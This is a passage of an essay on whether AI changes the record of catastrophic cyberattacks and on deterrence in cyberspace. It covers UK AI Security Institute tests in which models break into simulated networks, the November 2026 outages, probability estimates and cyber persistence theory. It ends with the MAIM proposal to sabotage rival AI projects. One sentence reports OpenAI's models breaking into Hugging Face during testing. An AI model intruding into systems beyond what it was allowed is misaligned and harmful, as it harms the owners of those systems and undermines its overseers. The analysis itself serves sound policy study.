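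Lawson traces the "day after" idea to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. It drew 100 million American viewers. President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had helped to change his views. RAND then used the name for a planning method that included its war games about cyberspace, and has since applied the method to AI. *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, reports on a "robot insurgency" scenario from a series of RAND exercises called "Day After Artificial General Intelligence".

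In the 1990s, RAND wrote a scenario in which Iran attacked the United States and its neighbours through their computers. In 2026 the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses so far. This is useful evidence because Iran has had a strong motive and thirty years to prepare, but it does not count as a failed prediction because RAND's scenario was not a forecast.

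He also asks who gains from such exercises, which in his view can work as sophisticated marketing, with a company telling a particular audience the story it wants them to hear. Here the audience is Congress, and the story favours a response that benefits the company. One of his headings borrows the racketeer's line that it would be a shame if something bad were to happen. He does not object to contingency planning, and he notes that political scientists have been making war games more systematic.

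Curi's reporting supports him on the companies' aim, since the executives said they wanted to influence legislation. SAIC is also a precedent, as the contractor's staff warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor in the 1990s while it sold computer security. But SAIC was warning about other people's attacks, whereas AI companies are warning about their own product and expect the public to blame them and some politicians to demand a ban or a pause. A company that simply wanted to avoid regulation might do better to keep quiet, but one that expects regulation anyway and would like to write it has good reason to give these warnings.

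In Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other firms tell hospitals, water plants and other organisations that they have only months to prepare. Several of those firms sell the means of preparing. This financial motive does not show that the warning is false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people who do not sell AI.

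### Evidence that the old record may not hold

The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had made much the same forecast in June 2026. It warned that AI models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm government and business defences were months away, as Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*. Because this forecast is about what models can do, researchers can test it without waiting for a disaster.

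The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, runs such tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The institute then built harder networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The hardest has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models got through it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did.

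GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute itself. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which argues that the models change the risk for every organisation.

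Conditions in the test favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Getting into a company's network is also not enough to cause a lasting blackout, as the brief power cuts in Ukraine had shown.

Evidence from real attacks arrived at about the same time. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin 2026) reports that experts had by then seen AI uncover many more vulnerabilities, but had not seen a corresponding rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’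 in AI-driven attacks* (Martin 2026), the agency said that attackers were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently. It also said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, that the activity was easy to detect for now, and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) followed with a warning on 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. The FBI did not name the victims or the attackers, as Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. That same week, the US cyber security agency,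 CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

The June forecast has been largely accurate about capability, and attacks have increased. None of these agencies has reported an attack that cut off power, water or banking for a large population.

### The outages of November 2026

For a few days in November, many people thought that such an attack had begun. On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service Exchange Online failed for nearly a day, leaving 450 million users without their inboxes. Other Microsoft services also failed. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that more than 30 hours after starting its investigation, the company still could not say when it would fully resolve the problem. Microsoft first blamed two bugs in its network software, one of which had gone unnoticed for three months.

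The next afternoon, at about 3:30 Eastern time, network instability spread across 17 of the 22 centres that control US air traffic between airports. The government stopped departures nationwide until 8:15 in the evening, and airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance, as Boggs (2026) reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, later gave a fuller account, which Hanson (2026) reported in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The company said that two types of router were incompatible, that a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the conflict worse, and that the system received more messages than it could handle.

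Smaller failures followed. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase froze balances in the bank's mobile app and delayed transactions for a couple of hours, which also affected partner banks. On Monday 16 November, United Airlines lost a tool that calculates the weight of departing aircraft. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* that the outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights. On Tuesday, the US National Security Agency's internal network for classified information, NSANet, went down. Officials said it was not an attack but gave no cause. Apple blamed a technical problem for an outage in the same period.

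Zack Whittaker, a journalist who has covered cyber security for more than a decade, writes that "is it cyber?" is one of the first questions he hears after any large outage, and that the answer is almost always no. In *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026), he says people suspect cyber attacks because the Microsoft and airport failures happened close together and because of recent news of AI-driven attacks. After one big outage, people and reporters also notice small ones that they would usually ignore. An earlier Microsoft outage, in September, lasted longer but received much less attention.

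People had other reasons to be suspicious. Hackers had broken into several US agencies that autumn, and the Department of Agriculture, whose systems were among those disrupted in November, reported a cyber security incident. The services that failed were also similar to those in the Axios story a month earlier. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that officials had "looked very closely" at the other outages and ruled out cyberattacks.

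### Was AI-driven patching to blame?

Clayton offered another explanation that still involved AI. He said companies were patching vulnerabilities on a "much larger scale" than before. Frontier models had found thousands of flaws in a few months, so administrators had to install more patches with less time to test them, and a hurried patch can break something else. According to Horne, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

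Adam Segal, who directs the cyberspace programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the same argument on 2 December. He thought the Microsoft outage seemed to come from patching and the airport failure from "some type of update". His host, James Lindsay, suggested that delayed flights and a few hours without a bank balance might be a small sacrifice to prevent worse attacks.

The two best-documented cases give this argument little support. In its own report on 20 November, Microsoft (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct email traffic. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: reduced capacity from planned maintenance, extra traffic from the Teams messaging service, and peak North American use. The maintenance may have included patching, so the report does not refute Segal, but Microsoft does not list a patch among the causes. According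 to L3Harris, the airport failure began with the incompatible routers. The switch from copper wire to fibre worsened the failure but did not start it, and was part of a planned upgrade that was already more than 70 percent finished.

Whittaker prefers an older explanation, that airlines and other industries have put off replacing ageing systems for decades and have laid off people who understood them. Airlines had suffered several similar failures in the previous year or so. He is also not sure that outages have become more frequent, which the patching theory assumes. Testing the theory would require counting outages before and after the flood of AI-found vulnerabilities, and comparing organisations that patched quickly with those that did not. Until someone collects these figures, the theory remains a reasonable guess about some of the failures.

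The outages weaken one long-standing argument against the Pearl Harbor comparison, that networks are too dispersed and varied for a single attack to do great damage. In November a defect in one company's configuration cut off 450 million people, and an attacker who found a similar defect might have done the same. But the outages also support Lawson's view that societies cope with infrastructure failures, because travellers and office workers lost a day or two and then carried on.

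### How much the old record is worth

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event with a short record, turns the history into a number. If an event has occurred in s of the past n years, the rule puts the chance that it will occur in the next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without, so that a clean record never gives a probability of zero. In the 35 years from 1991 to 2025, no cyberattack matched Panetta's description of physical destruction, loss of life and a paralysed nation, so the rule gives an estimate of 1/37, or about 2.7 percent a year. If the threshold is lowered to count NotPetya, because of the disruption it caused in Ukraine, the estimate doubles to 2/37, or 5.4 percent.

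Now suppose that the evidence of 2026 is ten times more likely if a catastrophic attack will come within a year than if it will not. Under Bayes' rule, this evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. A probability of 1/37 means odds of 1 to 36, which become 10 to 36, a probability of 10/46, or about 22 percent.

The factor of ten is an assumption and may be too high. The UK test measured skill, not intentions, so OpenAI's models would probably have passed it whether or not anyone was going to attack a power grid. A factor of three gives 7.7 percent. It would also be a mistake to multiply the odds by ten for each new warning, which would give 74 percent after two warnings. The warnings are not independent, because the NCSC advised on the test networks and the agencies draw on many of the same incidents.

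The choice of years matters even more. Laplace's rule assumes that next year belongs to the same reference class as the past years, meaning that the same process produces them all. Few essential services depended on networks in 1991, so the early years may deserve little weight. Someone could instead start counting in 2016, after the first Ukrainian blackout had shown that hackers could cut off power. If AI has changed the process entirely, none of the 35 years belongs in the estimate.

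| Past years that count | Chance in the next year | After evidence ten times likelier if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (1991 to 2025) | 1/37, or 2.7% | 22% |
| 10 (2016 to 2025) | 1/12, or 8.3% | 48% |
| None | 1/2, or 50% | 91% |

The bottom row mostly reflects how little is known. Calculating in months instead of years only raises the 2.7 percent to 2.8 percent, but it raises the 50 percent to 92 percent. The row also counts the test results twice if they are the reason both for discarding the old years and for multiplying by ten.

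Whether AI creates a new reference class depends on why no catastrophe happened before. One possibility is that the states able to cause one chose not to because they feared retaliation or had nothing to gain, and more skill would not change that. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it is highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. If so, the record from before AI keeps much of its predictive value.

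Alternatively, people who would have accepted the consequences may have lacked the skill, in which case cheap AI removes the obstacle. Curi describes a campaign against South Korean financial organisations in which one hacker allegedly used AI to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. There may also be a new kind of attacker with no human motive. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) covers an episode in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The record from 1991 to 2025 contains nothing comparable. Both explanations are probably partly true, which would put the chance well above 2.7 percent, but the evidence does not justify the near-certainty of the insiders who spoke to Axios.

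### What recurs from the Pearl Harbor warnings

The companies' scenario repeats the old prediction of a single, recognisable disaster followed by a political reckoning. The harm so far has been more scattered. Segal says the recent hacks of US agencies so far seem to involve data theft or other espionage rather than attempts to take out infrastructure, although he adds that Iranian hackers, who would be more interested in disruption, may be behind some of them. In October North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. A government that plans for a blackout may give too little attention to theft, as with the break-ins at Yahoo and the Office of Personnel Management.

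The picture also led people to look for an enemy behind the outages, when the causes were router and maintenance problems. It encourages politicians to wait for a catastrophe before they legislate, although lesser failures have often been enough. Less than three weeks after the airport failure, a Senate panel had scheduled a hearing called "Preventing the Next Ground Stop".

The evidence, however, is much better than in the 1990s, when officials relied on a count of attacks on the Pentagon that was mostly guesswork. The AI Security Institute counted successful and failed runs, compared models and disclosed the conditions that made its test easier. Critics who dismiss the new warnings because the old ones did not come true are also relying on an analogy. It holds only if attackers face the same limits as before, and the tests give a specific reason to doubt that they do.

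The new forecasts will also be easier to check. The one in the Axios story expires on 9 October 2027. In November 2026 the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years. That forecast is more likely to come true because it requires only attacks, not a catastrophe, and the FBI has already reported such attacks on infrastructure sectors around the world.

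## Nuclear deterrence applied to cyberspace

States that could black out a rival's cities with a cyberattack may have held back because they feared retaliation. This explanation comes from the nuclear age, when American strategists had to work out how a country with no defence against missiles could still prevent an attack. Many officials who later took up cyber policy had spent their careers on that problem. In a 2011 Brookings article, Noah Shachtman and Peter Singer quote Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, who called the Cold War and cyber security "eerily similar". They also describe a reported Pentagon doctrine of "equivalence", which would let the United States answer a cyberattack with another kind of force. They saw it as a copy of flexible response, a 1960s doctrine that allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack.

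### What deterrence requires

The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an action by making them believe it will cost them more than they expect to gain. An attacker who reasons in this way goes ahead only if

s × b > p × c + d

Here b is the benefit of a successful attack, and s is the chance of success. The harm that retaliation would do to the attacker is c, and p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates. The downsides that arise without any retaliation, such as the effort of the attack or damage to the attacker's own trade, are d. Deterrence by punishment raises p × c, while deterrence by denial lowers s or raises d. All of these values are the attacker's estimates, so a threat can deter only an attacker who knows about it.

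Nuclear retaliation does so much harm (c) that it can deter an attack even when its probability (p) is small. An attacker who sees a 5 percent chance of retaliation that would do 1,000 units of harm faces an expected loss of 50 and will not attack for a prize of 40. A spy, by contrast, might value aircraft blueprints at 10, expect a 90 percent chance of getting them, and see a 10 percent chance of sanctions that would do 20 units of harm. The expected gain is 9 and the expected punishment is 2, so the theft would still be worthwhile if the victim doubled the sanctions.

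Nuclear deterrence had five preconditions. The victim would know who had attacked, and both sides knew what counted as an attack. The threat to retaliate was credible, each side could see enough of the other's weapons to fear them, and nobody used nuclear weapons in war after 1945.

### Knowing the attacker

William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that "a missile comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and scientists can often trace nuclear material from its isotopes. Malicious code is available to anyone who can write or buy it.

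Investigators usually start with the code, the servers that controlled it and the hours when the intruders worked, and compare these with earlier attacks. A careful attacker routes traffic through machines in several countries, and finding the right machine does not establish who gave the order. Intelligence agencies may add evidence from intercepted messages or human sources. Early guesses can be wrong. Many people blamed Russia when hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but in 2015 US prosecutors charged a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

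Nye separates three audiences for attribution. The victim's government needs enough confidence to act, but not proof that would satisfy a court. The attacker knows what it did and has to guess how much the victim knows. The public may want evidence, but releasing it can expose how it was collected. After the Sony attack in 2014, many technical experts doubted the US government's claim that North Korea was responsible. Their doubts eased when the press reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but the report also gave away a valuable source.

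Attribution has improved since Lynn wrote. In 2018 Russian hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics with code disguised as North Korean, and private researchers exposed the forgery within weeks. That July the US Justice Department charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers by name over the theft of Democratic Party emails in 2016. The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that attribution is easiest for the largest attacks, because they leave more traces and victims investigate them harder. This precondition for deterrence is therefore partly met, at least for serious attacks by states.

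### Thresholds, credibility, visibility and rare use

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but computer intrusions range from those that deface a website to those that could kill people, and spying can look the same as preparation for sabotage. A head of US Cyber Command told senators there was no international consensus on what counts as a use of force in cyberspace. A government could announce its own threshold, but Nye notes that a precise one invites opponents to operate just below it. The United States tried to prevent every nuclear attack, but it tries only to reduce much hostile activity online, as it does with crime.

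The credibility of a deterrent threat depends on whether it is proportionate to the attack. Few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over stolen emails, although the Defense Science Board concluded in 2013 that nuclear weapons should remain the ultimate response to a cyberattack. Richard Clarke and Robert Knake, whom Nye quotes, argue that Americans depend so heavily on networks that Washington should be afraid to start a large exchange of cyberattacks. In September 2016, President Obama reportedly warned Vladimir Putin about interfering in the election, and Washington sent another warning over a hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and officials called this a success for deterrence, but critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals.

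A harder problem is that demonstrating a cyber weapon lets the target patch the flaw the weapon relies on, whereas a government can parade a missile without making it less dangerous. A victim can even disarm an unknown attacker by publishing the attack code. The US general James Cartwright wanted the world to know that the United States had offensive cyber capabilities, but an opponent cannot learn from a general reputation what it stands to lose.

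Each year that nuclear weapons have gone unused since 1945 has strengthened the inhibition against using them. The Pentagon, by contrast, has reported more than 10 million attempted cyber intrusions a day. Most are trivial, but no taboo can form against something that happens so often. At best, states could come to treat certain targets or levels of damage as off limits.

### Pirates, criminals and a wider kind of deterrence

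Shachtman and Singer called the Cold War the "wrong war" to learn from. The Cold War had two main powers and a small nuclear club, whereas the actors in cyberspace by 2011 included more than 100 states with cyber units, as well as criminal gangs and teenagers. They also thought the comparison exaggerated the damage from cyberattacks. Russian cyberattacks took down some Georgian government websites for a few days in 2008, while an elderly woman digging for scrap metal disconnected neighbouring Armenia by cutting a cable with her shovel. Preparing for a first strike distracted officials from online crime and industrial espionage, which the British government estimated cost businesses in Britain $43.5 billion a year.

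Shachtman and Singer proposed a comparison with piracy and privateering. During the War of 1812 the United States had 23 navy ships and more than 517 privateers, yet 42 nations agreed to abolish privateering in 1856. Governments had closed the markets for stolen goods, pressured the ports that sheltered pirates, and built up treaties on open trade. Shachtman and Singer wanted similar action against companies and countries that shelter online crime. In one encouraging case, worldwide spam fell by 70 percent when a single web host, McColo, went offline.

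The piracy comparison also holds only if the strongest states no longer want privateers. In August 2026 the White House authorised private cyber firms to strike foreign targets. *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns* (Tucker, 2026) describes this as a revival of "privateering for the digital age". Shachtman and Singer had used the same history to argue for ending the practice.

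Nye also calls the nuclear comparison misleading, but he thinks deterrence is still possible if people stop equating it with massive retaliation. He points to the Second World War, when fear of retaliation kept Hitler from using chemical weapons against Britain, although it did not stop the bombing of cities. Nye's version of deterrence has four mechanisms, including punishment, denial and norms. Punishment can include sanctions and prosecutions as well as force. Denial includes backup systems that make an attack seem futile. Norms deter because a state that breaks them damages its reputation.

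Under the fourth mechanism, entanglement, an attack harms the attacker even if nobody retaliates. In 2009 the Chinese military urged its government to sell dollars to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank objected that this would hurt China too, and the government sided with the bank. A Chinese attack on the American power grid would also hurt China, but North Korea has less to lose because it trades little.

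Nye's account fits the evidence better than the nuclear analogy, but it is harder to refute because its four mechanisms let an analyst describe almost any restraint as deterrence. Nye considers the label mainly a semantic question and warns that showing what caused restraint in a particular case takes careful reconstruction.

### From restraint to persistent engagement

US policy at first favoured denial, partly because attribution was difficult. In its 2015 strategy, the Defense Department put more weight on retaliation but also promised that the military would follow a "doctrine of restraint" and would normally turn to network defence and law enforcement before attacking anyone's computers. Senator Angus King complained that year that the country could only "defend, defend, defend and never punch back". Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, answered that the United States could punish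 a cyberattack by other means.

In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and the political scientist Richard Harknett argued that deterrence cannot succeed in cyberspace because it is meant to prevent contact, and networks keep states in "constant contact". They proposed that the United States continuously take the initiative against its adversaries instead.

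They later developed this into cyber persistence theory with Emily Goldman of US Cyber Command. NSI's *How strategy must align* (2023), a set of briefing slides on the theory, compares cyberspace with the 1916 battle of Verdun, where the defence had the advantage and losses eventually ended the offensives. Nuclear weapons left no adequate defence, so states relied on threats. In cyberspace a state can defend itself, but only temporarily, because blocking one intrusion barely reduces the attacker's capacity to try another. According to *Binary error*, the Lowy Institute's review of the theorists' book, they consider the network as a whole resilient, so they expect constant exploitation without collapse.

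In *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics and Escalation* (2018), Fischerkeller and Harknett also predicted that rivals would learn from repeated encounters which operations the other side would tolerate, and would settle into "agreed competition" below the level of war without needing a treaty. They were answering policymakers who feared that a more active posture would start a larger conflict.

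Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement in 2018, and the Defense Department said it would "defend forward" by disrupting attacks at their source. President Trump made it easier for the military to get approval for such operations. The government still pursued deterrence. In the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), Trump promised to "deter and, if necessary, punish" those who used cyber tools for malicious purposes.

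In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created and King co-chaired, tried to combine the two approaches. It was named after an exercise in which President Eisenhower's advisers compared strategies towards the Soviet Union. The commission's "layered cyber deterrence" had three parts: shaping behaviour through norms and alliances, denying attackers any benefit, and imposing costs. It treated persistent engagement as a way of imposing costs. Three years later, deterrence seemed to be losing influence. Fischerkeller (2023) notes in his slides, *Cyber Persistence and National Security*, that deterrence "is not mentioned at all" in what appears to be the 2023 national strategy.

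Deterrence returned to US cyber policy in 2026. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) promises that the administration will act "proactively" against threats and will not confine its responses to cyberspace. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the document's six pillars mirrors earlier policy. In April, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told senators that a coming military strategy would provide options "to deter conflict", according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*. In September, DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported that officials had previewed a plan that stressed offensive operations and AI. Capacity is a problem for either approach, since Sutton said, also in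 September, that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what her forces could carry out, according to Otto's *Pentagon cyber chief* (2026).

### Was deterrence ever tried?

Some critics think deterrence has failed only because the United States seldom punished anyone. The Cipher Brief (2026) complains that Russia and China have repeatedly targeted American infrastructure "without a meaningful response". Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies write in *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* that it is "past time to restore deterrence". In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi find that the United States still lacks a credible deterrent against Chinese hacking and recommend punishing attackers as well as strengthening networks.

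This position has some merit, since we can learn little about strong threats from the failure of weak ones. But its supporters can explain every failure by saying that the punishment was too mild, unless they specify in advance how severe it must be.

The closest thing to a fair test of deterrence in cyberspace was the American effort to stop Chinese theft of trade secrets. The United States demanded an end to one practice, spying on companies for commercial advantage. It charged five Chinese military officers in May 2014 and threatened sanctions in the summer of 2015. That September President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct such theft. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. That timing is consistent with the indictments having had an effect, but Xi was also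 reorganising the Chinese military and fighting corruption in it, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. Punishment probably helped in this case, where the culprits were known, the demand was clear and the penalty was believable.

### What the data and experiments found

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness tested the larger claims about cyber conflict by counting publicly known incidents between rival states. In a 2014 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, they found about 110 incidents from 2001 to 2011, involving only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals they studied. In *Cyber Strategy* (2018), written with Benjamin Jensen, they extended the record to 192 operations from 2000 to 2014 and found that the target had made a concession in 11 cases, or just under 6 percent.

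These figures count against the idea that cyberattacks are a strong means of coercion. However, the denominator includes many spying operations, which were meant to gather information rather than win a concession. The data also leave out secret operations, and a government that gives in to a private threat has good reason to hide it.

Jacquelyn Schneider studied how officials might behave in a crisis, using six wargames that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the American side did not launch cyberattacks until conventional fighting had begun. Players worried that such attacks would escalate the crisis, yet they were reluctant to retaliate with force when the other side attacked their networks. Sarah Kreps and Schneider found a similar attitude among the American public in a 2019 survey experiment, which described attacks with the same effects and varied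 only the means. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one.

A later game raised more serious concerns. Schneider and two colleagues had 580 players manage a crisis between nuclear powers. Some teams had a tool for hacking the other side's nuclear command network, and some knew that their own network was vulnerable. Teams confident in their hacking tool became more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Fear about their own weakness did not push vulnerable teams to use nuclear weapons first, but they sometimes automated their launch decisions or delegated them to subordinates.

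Players in a game do not face real deaths or elections, so the results are suggestive at best. If they hold and victims rarely answer a cyberattack with force, a crisis is less likely to escalate, but threats to retaliate with force are also less believable and so deter less.

Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that whether cyber operations are stabilizing depends on the political situation. In calm periods, they can release pressure by giving leaders an option short of violence, but in a severe crisis they could tempt a state to strike first. Nearly all real incidents come from calmer periods, so the good record may not predict what would happen in a confrontation over Taiwan, for example.

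### Has persistent engagement worked better?

Defenders of persistent engagement can point to several operations. On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had posed as American voters in 2016. In December 2021 it sent a team to Ukraine that searched networks for intruders before the invasion. Cyber Command also disrupted the TrickBot botnet before the 2020 election, but its criminal operators were infecting new machines again the following year.

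Individual successes do not show that the strategy has made cyberspace more secure. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, propose judging it by whether attacks by states have become fewer or less severe. After eight years of the strategy, they see no obvious decline, and they think the consequences of cyber campaigns keep getting worse. They also observe that the command's reports to Congress list dozens of activities but no adversary that backed down. The steepest drop in hostile activity they cite, in Chinese commercial theft, followed political pressure and happened before the strategy began.

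The lack of a decline is not conclusive, because attacks might have increased faster without American operations. A better test would compare hacking groups that Cyber Command disrupted with similar groups that it left alone, before and after the operations. Most of the data for this are secret, but Cyber Command could still say in advance what result would count as failure, which Healey asked for in 2018. Without such a standard, its leaders can always respond to disappointing results by asking for more operations.

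The forecast about escalation has been more accurate. Fischerkeller and Harknett predicted that American operations would not start a war, and so far they have not. But Healey and Snyder doubt that this is because rivals have learned shared limits, since great powers have generally avoided fighting each other for eight decades. They also see more danger now that American leaders speak of dominating cyberspace. Competitors can tolerate each other's moves when each wants only a reasonable share of the gains, but a state has more reason to take risks if it expects its rival to seek supremacy.

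In *A Rejoinder to Healey and Snyder* (October 2026), Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett note that their theory has permeated the national cyber strategies of many countries. Its popularity shows that officials find it a convincing description of their work, but not that it is correct, since deterrence was at least as popular when Fischerkeller and Harknett first criticised it.

### Why no major power has launched a catastrophic attack

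Both sides of the debate cite the absence of a catastrophic cyberattack between major powers as evidence for their view. Lindsay argues that deterrence "works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else", which fits a record of frequent small attacks and no large ones.

The same record would also result if catastrophic attacks were hard to carry out. *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (Maschmeyer, 2022) explains why they might be. An operation that depends on secretly exploiting someone else's system involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who hurry are more likely to make mistakes, and those who try to do more damage are more likely to lose control or be discovered. Operations therefore tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. A third possibility is that catastrophic attacks have little value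 because a state willing to start a war could use missiles instead.

These explanations lead to different expectations:

| Evidence | Fear of retaliation | Difficulty | Little value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A skilled state fights a weaker enemy | It causes severe damage through networks | It tries and mostly falls short | It relies on bombs and missiles |
| Attacks become cheap and reliable | Major powers still hold back | Major powers attack more | Major powers still hold back |
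| Historians open government records | Leaders worried about the response | Leaders doubted that the attack would work | Leaders preferred other means |

Russia's war against Ukraine is the best available case for the first row. Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so fear of Ukrainian retaliation can hardly have restrained its hackers. Ukrainian defenders stopped a Russian cyberattack on the power grid in April 2022, and in December 2023 Russian hackers shut down the mobile network of Kyivstar, which had about 24 million customers, for several days. But missiles and drones did far more lasting damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than cyberattacks did. This suggests that difficulty and low value limited Russia's cyberattacks more than fear did, although Ukraine had years of practice at defending itself and a great deal of foreign help.

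American decisions provide some of the evidence for the last row. According to Nye, former officials told researchers that legal limits and doubts about measuring the damage may have kept the United States from using cyber weapons against air defences in Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011. Neither country could have threatened serious retaliation. By contrast, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that in 2016 the Obama administration limited its response to Russian election interference partly because it feared provoking further attacks. Fear of retaliation can therefore restrain a major power, at least when it is deciding how to respond.

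Deterrence has not kept Russia's hackers away from NATO countries altogether. In December 2025 hackers attacked wind and solar farms and a large heating plant in Poland, and Polish officials blamed Russia. The attack caused no blackout, so it does not show whether Russia would have risked a larger attack.

Difficulty probably explains most of the record below the level of war. Fear of war in general very likely matters too for a deliberate attack that would kill thousands of people in a nuclear-armed country. The victim could respond with any weapon it has, and that threat does not require a separate theory of cyber deterrence.

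AI may soon provide evidence for the middle row, because it is making skilled attacks easier to carry out. If major powers continue to hold back while groups with less to lose cause serious damage, the case for deterrence will be stronger. Healey and Snyder think AI makes a cyber version of mutual assured destruction "slightly more plausible", because cyberweapons have so far not been destructive enough for it.

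## Deterrence by sabotage between AI powers

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a version of nuclear deterrence for AI with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) aims to prevent a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It proposes that rival powers do this by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name copies mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

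### What MAIM threatens, and when

The argument begins with AI that does AI research. A developer might run 10,000 copies of a system that works at 100 times human speed. If the copies designed their own successors without human help, the result would be what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion". Even if this sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A state that kept control of the resulting AI might invent a superweapon, such as a way to find every nuclear submarine, while one that lost control might endanger everyone. Rivals are in danger either way, so they have a motive to disable the project before it finishes.

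The trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project, and a recursion is the clearest example. Rivals would respond in steps:

1. Espionage against the developer's staff, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, making chips fail more often or stealing the model's weights (the numbers that define it).
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary.
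5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

MAIM's event forecast is that states will sabotage any rival's bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this the default and say it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. MAIM's policy forecast is that a few measures can keep the standoff stable. Governments would explain the steps of escalation to each other in advance and prepare more cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles. They would build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection so that rivals leave ordinary consumer services alone. They would also agree not to fortify data centres, as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. The standoff is meant to give states time to improve inspection rather than to last for decades.

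### Prevention in place of retaliation

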